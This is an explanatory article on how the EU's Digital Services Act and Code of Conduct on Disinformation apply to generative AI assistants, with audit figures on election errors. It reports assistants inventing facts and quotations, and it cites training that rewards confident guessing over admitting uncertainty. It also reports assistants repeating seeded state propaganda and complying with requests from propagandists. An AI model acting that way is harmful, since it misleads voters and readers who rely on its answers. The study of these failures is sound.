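# EU disinformation rules and generative AI assistants: the Digital Services Act and the Code of Conduct on Disinformation

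## The EU's rules on disinformation and the services they were written for

The European Union's two main instruments against online disinformation are the *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022), a binding regulation, and the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), which companies and other organisations join voluntarily. Both were written for services that carry, store or rank what other people publish, such as social networks, video platforms and search engines. Generative assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok instead answer a user's request with text, images or sound that an AI model produces on the spot. When an answer is false, the false statement often originates with the service itself.

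A voter might ask an assistant for the last day to register for a European Parliament election. The assistant might answer fluently but give a date one week after the real deadline, a date that no electoral authority, newspaper or campaign had published. A voter who relied on that answer would register too late and be unable to vote.

The example is simplified, but researchers have documented similar errors. In April 2024 Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group, asked Copilot, Gemini and two versions of ChatGPT about the coming election in ten EU languages (*Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?*, 2024). The group's follow-up, *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*, lists errors including wrong registration dates and invented details of national procedure, such as whether citizens could vote by post. Newer models still make such mistakes. In ISD's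 *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test ahead of the US midterm elections, Meta's model Muse Spark twice gave the date of election day as 4 November, one day late. NPR reported that Anthropic's Claude had given registration deadlines later than the real ones for a Michigan district, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

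A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. Retrieval means fetching web pages or other documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to write from. A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces and that appears in no source. The invented deadline in the example is a hallucination. A deadline copied from a page about the previous election would harm the voter just as much, but it would have a source that somebody could correct. States United's *AI and Elections* describes this second danger for the United States, where deadlines differ between jurisdictions and change with every election. The word "falsehood" here covers both errors and any other false or misleading output, whatever its cause or intent.

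Some assistants, such as ChatGPT, are stand-alone products. Others are built into another service, as Grok is in the social network X and Copilot Search is in Microsoft's search engine Bing. The difference matters legally because duties under the DSA depend on the kind of service and little on the technology behind it.

### The layers of the Digital Services Act

The DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022 and has applied to all online intermediaries in the EU since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. It builds on a 2000 directive on electronic commerce. Keller and Barata's *Digital Services Act* summarises it as an overhaul of the law on how intermediaries handle user content, with both immunities and obligations.

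The DSA regulates intermediary services. Article 3 lists three basic activities: transmitting information that a user provides ("mere conduit"), storing it briefly to speed up its onward transmission ("caching"), and storing it at the user's request ("hosting"). Typical examples are internet exchange points, content delivery networks and web hosts. Online search engines are defined separately, also as intermediary services. The regulation does not cover other services, even those that reach their customers through an intermediary service.

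The Digital Services Act places cumulative duties on intermediary services. A web host has the duties that apply to all intermediaries plus those specific to hosts, a social network has more, and the largest services have the most.

| Layer | What the service does | Duties that begin at this layer | Who supervises them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intermediary services | Transmit, cache or store what users provide | A contact point for authorities; a legal representative if the provider has no establishment in the EU; feedback to authorities on orders against illegal content | The Member State of the provider's main establishment |
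| Hosting services | Store information at a user's request | A channel for notices of illegal content; reasons for restrictions | The same Member State |
| Online platforms | Store that information and also disseminate it to the public | Complaint handling; out-of-court dispute settlement; cooperation with "trusted flaggers", expert bodies that report illegal content; transparency of advertising and recommender systems | The same Member State |
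| Very large online platforms (VLOPs) and search engines (VLOSEs) | Reach at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Yearly assessment of systemic risks; mitigation; independent audit; a public archive of advertisements; data access for researchers | The European Commission alone |

The threshold of 45 million corresponds to a tenth of the EU's population. The duties in the last row apply to a service that reaches it only after the Commission designates the service by formal decision. The provider then has four months from notification to comply. The Commission made its first designations on 25 April 2023, and on 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a VLOSE, as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

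The Member States and the Commission share supervision. Every Member State appoints a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent authority that enforces the regulation against providers with their main establishment in that country. A provider from outside the EU is supervised by the state where its legal representative is based, and if it has appointed none, any Member State may act against it. Only the Commission may supervise and enforce the extra duties of VLOPs and VLOSEs. It may also enforce the ordinary duties against these services, and the home state may do so only if the Commission has not opened proceedings for the same infringement. The coordinators meet in the European Board for Digital Services, an advisory body that the Commission chairs without a vote.

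The maximum fine at both levels is 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Lower maximums apply to procedural failings, such as 1% for supplying misleading information to a supervisor. Authorities can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a provider complies.

### Illegal content and lawful falsehoods

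None of these layers bans false statements. The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaches EU law or the law of a Member State, and it does not change those laws. A false accusation against a named person can be defamation under national law, and a false claim about a product can infringe consumer law. Disinformation can also be hate speech or terrorist content, in which case the ordinary legal remedies apply, as the European Commission noted in its 2021 guidance on the Code. But most falsehoods about public affairs break no law. For example, giving a wrong voter registration date is ordinarily lawful if there is no plan to keep people from voting.

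Under the DSA, a hosting service that learns of specific illegal content, for example through a well-substantiated notice, must quickly remove it or disable access to it to keep its protection from liability. The DSA has no equivalent rule for lawful falsehoods, and it does not impose a general duty on providers to monitor what passes through their services.

What it has instead is a duty for the largest services to look at aggregate effects. Article 34 obliges VLOPs and VLOSEs to assess "systemic risks" in four classes:

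- the dissemination of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, electoral processes and public security;
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

Article 35 then requires the provider to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. The word "disinformation" appears in the DSA's recitals but in neither article. The recitals are an explanatory preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own. Recital 84 asks providers to consider lawful information that adds to the risks, and to watch how people use their services "to disseminate or amplify misleading or deceptive content, including disinformation".

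A provider can meet these obligations without deleting lawful content. It might redesign a feature, adjust an algorithm or give users more information, and it has to weigh the effect of each measure on freedom of expression. One wrong date in one conversation is hardly a systemic risk, but thousands in the weeks before an election are a foreseeable negative effect on an electoral process. If the assistant were part of a designated service, the provider would have to address them. The provider of a standalone assistant with 30 million monthly users in the EU would have no such duty, regardless of how often the assistant made errors.

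### The Code and the question of intent

The DSA leaves much of the detail on disinformation to the Code. The Code dates from 2018, when parts of the industry agreed on self-regulatory standards. The Commission assessed its first period of implementation and published guidance on the shortcomings in May 2021. On 16 June 2022, 34 signatories presented a strengthened version, according to the history in *The Code*, a page on the Code's Transparency Centre website. In January 2025 the signatories applied to have the Code recognised as a code of conduct under Article 45 DSA. The Commission and the Board endorsed the text, almost unchanged, on 13 February 2025, and recognition took effect on 1 July 2025. Since then, the very large services among the signatories have had to undergo a yearly independent audit of their commitments, and the Code has served as a benchmark for compliance with Article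 35, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). Joining remains voluntary, and signatories choose the commitments they accept.

The Code takes its definitions from the European Democracy Action Plan, a Commission policy paper from 2020. Misinformation is false or misleading content that people share "without harmful intent", such as when someone passes false information to friends and family in good faith. Its effects can still be harmful. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads "with an intention to deceive or secure economic or political gain" and that may cause public harm. The same false registration date can therefore be either, depending on why a person posted it.

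The Code uses "Disinformation", capitalised, to cover both misinformation and disinformation in the narrow sense, along with influence operations and foreign interference. On this reading intent hardly matters, because the term includes innocent errors. But the Commission's guidance kept disinformation in the narrow sense as the main target. According to the European Commission's *Find out more about recent measures to strengthen the Code of Practice*, signatories should act on misinformation where there is a significant dimension of public harm, and with safeguards for free speech. A footnote to the Code also excludes "reporting errors", satire, parody, misleading advertising and clearly identified partisan commentary. That exclusion goes back to the 2018 Code. IRIS Merlin reported at the time that that Code confined disinformation to material created, presented and disseminated for economic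 gain or to deceive the public intentionally.

Even when the source is human, it is hard to tell intentional from inadvertent deception. *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), a report from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), calls the task "challenging, if not impossible, in many cases". In those cases somebody had a motive, but outsiders cannot see it. When an AI assistant gives a voter a hallucinated date, it is unclear whose motive to look for. The model computed a likely continuation of a text, and nothing in that computation amounts to a wish that the voter stay at home. The voter asked in good faith, and the company earns money from the assistant but not from the wrong date, which if anything makes the product worse.

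Other falsehoods from assistants do have an intent behind them. A user may ask an assistant for a fabricated news story and post it, in which case the user is the one who deceives. An assistant may also retrieve and repeat a false claim from a propaganda site, in which case the intent is that of the site's operators. The Code's terms can describe both cases, but they fit a plain error less well. "Misinformation" is the nearest label, but its definition is written for a person who believes what they pass on, and the drafters had no reason to ask whether a model believes anything. A provider could also try to call the wrong date a reporting error. The exclusion for reporting errors probably concerns journalism, judging by the other items in the footnote, but the footnote does not define the term.

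If researchers tell a company that its assistant gives wrong registration dates and the company does not fix the fault, later errors are harder to excuse as innocent mistakes, and the company's knowledge might partly substitute for intent. The title of Democracy Reporting International's follow-up hints at this shift from misinformation to disinformation. The shift is still hard to justify under the Code's wording, because tolerating a known defect resembles negligence more than an intention to deceive. Article 34 of the DSA avoids the problem because it covers risks that stem from the "design or functioning" of a service, whether or not anyone meant harm.

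### What the rules take for granted

Besides intent, much of the DSA and the Code assumes an author, an item of content and an act of dissemination, and these assumptions also fit an assistant poorly.

Under the DSA, the author of content is someone other than the service. The regulation's definitions of mere conduit, caching and hosting all refer to information "provided by a recipient of the service", and it defines content moderation as action against what recipients provide. In the case of the invented deadline, the recipient provided a question, and the provider's own system generated the false answer.

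A notice identifies a specific item of content for a moderator to remove. A post on a social network has an address and stays the same until somebody edits or deletes it, but an assistant writes a new answer to each request. Deleting a wrong date from one voter's conversation therefore does not correct the answer the next voter gets, which may repeat the date in other words, give a different wrong date or give the right one.

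Article 3 of the DSA defines dissemination to the public as making information available to a potentially unlimited number of third parties at the request of the person who provided it. Emails and private messages do not count, because they go to a limited group chosen by the sender. An assistant's answer goes only to the person who asked. Ten thousand voters could therefore each receive a wrong deadline in separate conversations without any dissemination to the public.

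## How assistants come to state falsehoods, and how often

An assistant can give a wrong registration deadline in four ways. The model may invent the date, the assistant may retrieve a page with the wrong date, the model may misreport a correct page, or a user may ask for a false date in order to publish it. These cases differ in who, if anyone, intends to deceive and in what the provider could do about it.

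### When the model invents a fact

A model without retrieval cannot look up facts. After "the deadline is", it will probably produce a date, even if its training text didn't establish the correct one. Rules on postal voting in a small country appear in few documents, so the model has learned little about them, but it writes about them just as fluently.

Training can encourage assistants to state falsehoods. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, cites OpenAI researchers who argue that standard training and testing "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. If a wrong answer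 instead loses a point, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and guessing scores better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%.

Invented quotations are among the clearest cases. When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the answer contained quotations attributed to a trade union and the city council that appeared in none of the cited pages. Across the study, 1,053 answers included direct quotations. Journalists found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of those answers, counting both altered and invented wording.

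Assistants can also invent facts when users misremember an event and build the mistake into a question. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested this with 100 questions per model on US and Canadian news, each with one altered detail. One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche were, although the matching description in the BBC's article was of the nine people who died. Four models that had answered 88–96% of ordinary questions correctly answered between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) of the altered ones correctly. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The researchers wrote the questions to mislead, so these figures are a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use.

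Nobody intends to deceive in these cases. The provider can intervene by rewarding a model during training for admitting uncertainty, or by designing the product to send voters to the electoral authority. Democracy Reporting International asked for the latter after it audited the most popular assistants during the 2025 German federal election and found both inaccurate and fabricated information. The provider can also switch on retrieval. When Suzgun and colleagues switched it off, accuracy on English-language questions about the day's news fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

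### When retrieval supplies a bad page

An assistant that uses retrieval turns the question into search queries, ranks the pages it finds and passes text from some of them to the model. The answer can be wrong even if it accurately reflects that text.

Suzgun and colleagues sorted 1,497 errors by cause. In 39% of them, the system had found too little relevant information or none, and in another 33% it had found a page on the right topic with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, but the models found English pages that gave 10–12% and answered from those. Many errors of the second kind are defensible as general knowledge, so the study's error rate somewhat overstates how often the models said something false.

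Assistants also draw on pages that are plainly unsuitable as sources. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, a claim the EBU and the BBC traced to a 2006 article. When Radio France asked about Elon Musk, Gemini presented material from a satirical programme as fact.

Assistants can repeat falsehoods from sources made to mislead. In July 2026 the US broadcaster NPR tested assistants together with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. One question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine and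 made the claim. Meta AI said it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

The video was made to deceive, whereas the 2006 article and the satirical programme were not. The provider can address all three by deciding which sites the search covers, how it ranks them and how old a page may be. It can also decline to answer. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. The provider can also supply better evidence. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes fact-checking tests in which open web search improved results only unevenly, while evidence that researchers had selected could help.

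### When the model misreports a sound source

An assistant may also find the right page and misreport its contents. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked Gemini how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, the answer included a claim that tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the cited article named the minister as the speaker.

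About a fifth of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified arose at this stage. The model misread the page, attached a fact to the wrong person or date, dropped a qualifier such as "proposed", or put its own inference ahead of the evidence. Their questions asked for a single detail, and a longer answer leaves more room for such errors. A study from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had no support in the cited sources. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small share were fabricated.

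A link to a reputable page makes a wrong answer more convincing, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Errors can also reduce trust in the publisher. In BBC research, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

Here again nobody means to deceive. The question and the page are both sound, so only the provider can prevent the error, for instance by having a second program check each claim and quotation against the retrieved text before the user sees the answer.

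### When a user orders the falsehood

A user who asks for a fake news report about a postponed election is not deceived by it, but it may deceive people who later read it on a social network or website with no sign that an assistant wrote it. The intent is the user's, and the provider's role is closer to that of a tool maker.

The provider can refuse the request, block accounts that keep making such requests, or mark the output so others can recognise it. Once the text is posted elsewhere, the provider can do little, and the platform that hosts it has to act. During the German campaign, Democracy Reporting International reported seven ads and posts from official party accounts on Facebook that contained unlabelled AI-generated material. It objected to their harmful stereotypes, so they illustrate how generated content spreads more than how often it is false.

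In its regular audits, NewsGuard puts each false claim to an assistant in a neutral question, in a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and in a request from someone who wants to spread it, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025). The headline rate combines all three, although complying with a propagandist's request is a different failure from misinforming a curious reader. Propagandists already use generative AI to publish more articles, according to NPR, and assistants may later retrieve those articles as sources when answering other users.

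### What outside tests have measured

Five larger tests give a rough idea of how often assistants state falsehoods: the three studies above, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), and *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit by Forum AI, a US company that evaluates how AI handles news.

| Test | Date | Material | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | 30 news questions in 14 languages; 2,709 answers from four assistants | A "significant issue" in the judgement of journalists | 45%; 20% for accuracy alone |
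| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news, put to 11 assistants | Repeating the claim | More than 28% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages; 12,600 answers from six models | Choosing a wrong option | 12% on average; from 4% to 31% by model |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | 3,136 prompts on US-focused topics; 12,542 answers from four assistants | At least one factual error in the judgement of AI graders | About 30% |
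| NPR | July 2026 | 30 English questions on 15 Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, put to six assistants | No clear and correct debunking | About 25% |

The rates are not comparable, because each test asked different questions and counted different things as failures. The EBU and BBC test came closest to ordinary use because it took its questions from real audience searches and used the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Reporters often cite its overall figure of 45%, but the largest part of that was sourcing. Significant sourcing problems, such as a missing link or a citation that did not support the claim, appeared in 31% of answers. Gemini raised the average, with sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, at 18–22%.

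The broadcasters had a stake in the study's result, because they told the assistants to use the broadcasters' journalism where possible and then had their own staff grade the answers, although the journalists did not know which assistant had written which answer. The results are also old, from when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o. In a comparison limited to the BBC's own answers, the share with significant issues had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

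NewsGuard's audits are more recent but narrower, measuring only whether an assistant resists a falsehood that is already circulating. The samples are small. In August 2025 Claude failed 10% of the time and Gemini 16.67%, according to The Decoder, which fits three and five failures in 30 prompts. With that sample size, one answer changes an assistant's score by more than three percentage points. The average failure rate across all assistants is also unstable, falling from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The monitor counts refusals to answer as failures, as well as repeated false claims.

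Counting refusals as failures changes the best-known result of the series. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that assistants repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so the combined rate fell from 49% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to updates that made assistants answer more prompts and gave them web access, which improved some answers and spread more falsehoods in others. For a voter, a refusal is usually safer than a false answer. The rate of repeated false claims had fallen to a little over 28% by January 2026, and NewsGuard ran another round in May 2026.

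The studies by Suzgun and colleagues and by Forum AI give almost opposite rankings. Suzgun and colleagues found Grok 4 right 95% of the time and GPT-5 85%, the lowest score among the newest models they tested. Forum AI found factual errors in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers and 43% of Grok's. The studies used different tasks and different model versions, with Forum AI's tests including the later GPT-5.5. A multiple-choice question tests one fact, while a long answer fails Forum AI's check if any of its facts is wrong. Forum AI's AI graders also disagreed with its human experts 14% of the time, a higher rate than the error rate it reported for ChatGPT. Neither ranking is a safe basis for advising voters on which assistant to use.

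Multiple-choice questions also overstate the models' accuracy. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. Elections do not seem to be an easy subject. Nearly 36% of the election answers in Forum AI's test contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

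The NPR test is the only one of the five that compared assistants with ordinary search. A search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and an assistant's answer failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. The assistants failed less often than the search engines, and AI summaries on search pages failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them, so how a company builds a model into its product seems to matter a great deal. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare" in normal use.

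Companies also dispute whether tests reflect what users see. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims online. OpenAI objected that the programming interface used in the tests differs from its consumer product. This objection partly applies to Suzgun and colleagues, who also used such interfaces, though with the companies' own web search switched on. It does not apply to the EBU and BBC, whose testers used the free consumer versions.

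Factual scores also miss some harm. Jordaan (2026) writes in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that assistants can get the facts right and still lend credence to a conspiracy theory through poor context and judgement. Recent work covers health less well. In February 2025 researchers asked five assistants about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and rated half of the answers "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. They chose fields where misinformation is common, and the models have changed since.

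For the EU, the largest gap in the evidence is language. Eleven of the 14 languages in the EBU and BBC study are official EU languages, but the newer tests are mostly in English. Suzgun and colleagues found that models scored close to their English results in French, but about ten points lower in Hindi than in the other languages. They attribute most of the Hindi gap to retrieval, because the models wrote fluent Hindi but often answered from English pages. Small EU languages with little online news might have the same problem, but the study tested none. In an earlier NewsGuard audit of seven languages, assistants failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*).

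### Do propaganda sites seed the models?

Researchers disagree about why assistants repeat state propaganda. Some think propagandists publish in bulk so that models will absorb their claims in training or retrieve them when answering questions. Others think assistants repeat propaganda mainly when few reliable outlets have covered a subject, which leaves them with little else to draw on.

NewsGuard supports the first explanation. According to its *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), Russia's Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, "was designed to infect the AI models". Ten assistants failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time in May 2025. That figure includes refusals, so the share of answers that repeated a claim may have been lower. It also measures only the effect on assistants, so it can't show what the operators intended. In the NPR test,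 state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a falsehood than in those where it succeeded, but a shortage of better sources on those subjects could produce the same pattern.

Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has evidence for the second explanation. Wack's working paper, as described by NPR, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Answers may improve greatly once fact-checking articles enter a model's training data. NPR also found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, so the problem may lie more in what is available online than in a weakness specific to the models. But Full Fact got misinformation from several models both before and after it published its own checks,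 so publishing accurate information evidently does not always correct the answers.

Some citations fit neither explanation. Claude cited the Chinese state tabloid *Global Times* when Forum AI asked what form of government the United States has, although reliable sources on that subject are plentiful. About 15% of all answers in that audit cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet, as did 35% of those on foreign policy. Such a citation suggests that the systems sometimes rank sources badly even when good ones are available, though it does not make an answer false.

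The two explanations are compatible, since an operator who wants to influence assistants would benefit from writing about obscure subjects, where a planted page has little competition. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the number of planted pages while holding reliable coverage constant, and none of the audits did that.

The remedy depends on the balance between them. A provider can exclude a known propaganda network from retrieval at once, but a claim learned in training may persist until the provider retrains or corrects the model. Exclusion does not help where no reliable page exists, and the assistant would then have to tell the user how weak the evidence is. ChatGPT did this in the NPR test when it warned that the figures for a Taiwanese petition appeared to come from Chinese state media.

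### From error rates to affected users

The number of people an assistant misleads depends on its error rate, how many people ask, and how many check the answer elsewhere. Suppose a million voters ask for a registration deadline and 5% of them, or 50,000, get a wrong date. If four in five of those 50,000 check the date elsewhere, 10,000 rely on the error. If only one in five checks, 40,000 do. The outside tests estimate only the error rate, and mostly with questions that the testers chose. The other two numbers matter just as much for judging whether the errors amount to a systemic risk.

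The share of respondents who use AI chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*. In the United Kingdom, one in five people use AI to access news, according to a survey by the media regulator Ofcom reported in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026). These news users can include people who ask only for football results, and the surveys do not measure how many questions concern elections or how many answers are wrong.

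User reports are weak evidence of how often assistants state falsehoods. Roughly half of US adults who get news from chatbots say they have seen information there that they believe is inaccurate, according to a survey that Suzgun and colleagues cite. But people can report only the errors they notice, and they may mistake correct information for errors. Conversation logs could show how often voters ask about deadlines and what assistants tell them, but providers hold these logs. Outsiders can study them only if providers share them or the law grants access.

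Logs would still not show whether users believe the answers. Just over a third of UK adults told the BBC that they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries, and almost half of those under 35 did. That general trust makes users more likely to believe a particular false answer, but it doesn't prove that they do. In experiments cited by Suzgun and colleagues, conversations with AI shifted people's political attitudes, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Those experiments measured attitudes, though, and the harm from a wrong deadline depends on what a voter does next. To measure that, researchers would have to follow people after the conversation and find out whether they checked the date.

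## Which legal category an assistant falls into

The DSA applies only to intermediary services, so it covers an assistant's false answer only if the assistant, or the part that produced the answer, is such a service. Under recital 15, a company that offers several services has duties only for those within the regulation's scope. ChatGPT can search the web, answer from the model alone, store old conversations and create links to them, and offer customised versions that other users have built. Legal scholars have disagreed since 2023 about how to classify these functions. The Commission settled part of the dispute in August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

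### Hosting and the origin of the text

Mere conduit and caching are easy to rule out because both pass on what a user has provided, whereas an assistant composes a reply to it. Hosting is harder to rule out. Article 3(g)(iii) requires that the stored information come from a user and be stored at that user's request.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other large generative AI models* (2023) that assistants do not meet this definition. Users request information through their prompts but can "hardly be said to provide" it, because the model produces the text. Their second argument relies on the EU Court of Justice's eBay judgment, under which a marketplace can lose its protection as a host if it gives up its neutral position, for example by promoting sellers' offers; a company whose model writes the text interferes far more than that. In *Between search and platform*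 (2026), Lorente and Gardhouse accept this position for the model's answers, but not for the service as a whole.

The argument about who provides the text is stronger than the one from the eBay judgment. The eBay judgment concerned liability, and under recital 41 of the DSA the other duties of intermediaries are independent of liability, so a company could lose its protection from liability for a text and still run a hosting service.

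Lorente and Gardhouse look instead at the prompts, which do come from the user. ChatGPT stores them so that the user can continue a conversation or return to it later. In their view, anyone who uses such a service implicitly asks for that storage. They point out that recital 14 requires a "direct request" before information counts as disseminated to the public, while the definition of hosting mentions only a request. They report that Botero Arcila reached a similar conclusion in *Is it a platform? Is it a search engine? It's Chat GPT!* (2023), comparing ChatGPT's storage of queries with Google's advertising service AdWords, which counts as hosting. *Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, Verfassungsblog, 2026) also points to the feedback that assistants keep to personalise later answers.

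An implied request is a weak basis for a legal category. A translation tool or an online tax calculator may also keep what people type into it, and on this reasoning both would be hosting services. The definition of hosting also fits poorly when the assistant itself produces the falsehood. If ChatGPT gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, the voter has provided only a harmless question. The definition fits better when a user types in a false deadline and asks for a leaflet about it, because the user has then provided the falsehood.

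OpenAI seems to accept that the hosting rules apply to at least part of what it offers. Its help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* links to a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which applies to hosting services. OpenAI does not specify there which features it regards as hosting.

### Shared chats and custom GPTs

An ordinary answer does not make an assistant an online platform, because only the person who asked receives it. Two features of ChatGPT come closer to dissemination to the public.

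The first is the shared chat. A user can create a link that opens a conversation for anyone who has it, without further approval. Under recital 14, however, information must be easily accessible to users in general, without further action by the person who provided it. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that shared chats do not meet this test, because ChatGPT has no public directory or feed where strangers could find them. The user still has to pass the link on. If a voter uses Facebook to post a link to a chat that gives a wrong deadline, the post reaches the public through Facebook, which has its own duties as a platform.

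This classification depends on the interface's design, so a company could change it with one update. Lorente and Gardhouse note that Meta had begun to show users' conversations with its assistant publicly, which arguably makes that assistant an online platform. OpenAI's assistant would arguably become one too if the company added a public gallery or a search function for shared chats.

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT to which a paying user has added instructions and documents. Their makers can publish them, and any registered user can find them through a search inside ChatGPT. If a local association publishes a custom GPT for voters and uploads a leaflet with the previous election's deadline, the association has provided the information, OpenAI stores it, and the public can use it. Lorente and Gardhouse therefore classify public custom GPTs as an online platform.

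Their conclusion is plausible but not certain. The public usually sees an answer the model wrote from the leaflet, not the leaflet itself. The definition in Article 3(i) also has an exception, which Lorente and Gardhouse omit when they quote it. A service is not an online platform if dissemination to the public is only a minor feature of another service, cannot for technical reasons be used without that service, and is not a way around the rules. Recital 13 gives the comments section of an online newspaper as an example. OpenAI could invoke the exception because custom GPTs do not run without ChatGPT. The dispute would be about whether they are a minor feature.

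Even if custom GPTs are a platform, they may have too few users to be a very large one. Under Article 3(p), the active recipients of a platform are the people who ask it to host information or who see information that it hosts and disseminates. OpenAI has published no EU user figure for custom GPTs, as Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge, so outsiders cannot check whether they reach the threshold of 45 million.

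### Searching "in principle, all websites"

Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language. The query can be on any subject and can be a keyword, a phrase, a voice request or other input. The results can be "in any format" in which the user can find information related to the request.

ChatGPT with web search fits most of this wording well. OpenAI draws on outside search providers and on content from partners, and users can make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine. Some publishers block it, but the words "in principle" allow for gaps. Google's index has gaps too, holding about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, according to an estimate cited by Lorente and Gardhouse. The words "any format" cover a written paragraph as well as a list of links. Vermeulen and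 Lemoine relied on this definition in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access, as they recall in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, supports the view that an assistant can be a search engine under the DSA. *Recital 119*, which the European Commission reproduces on its AI Act website, states that AI systems may be intermediary services or parts of them, and that the DSA "should be interpreted in a technology-neutral manner". It gives the example of a chatbot that searches in principle all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and generates a single output from several sources. This closely describes ChatGPT with search. A recital in a later law cannot change the DSA's definition, but it shows that the EU's legislators saw no contradiction between generating text and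 running a search engine.

The same recital gives less support for covering an assistant that answers from the model alone, because it covers chatbots only "to the extent that" they search websites. Lorente and Gardhouse nevertheless want to include such answers. They argue that training compresses much of the internet into the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. They cite research in which models recalled many facts through simple, interpretable operations on their internal representations, and they regard this as the functional equivalent of looking something up in an index. A person who wants to know the registration deadline has the same need and uses the same chat window whether or not the assistant searches the web.

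The wording of Article 3(j) weighs against classifying a model without retrieval as a search engine. The article requires a search of websites, and such a model does not consult any when it answers. It may give a deadline that has never appeared on any website. If that answer counted as a search result, any source of general answers would be a search engine, perhaps even a printed encyclopaedia put online.

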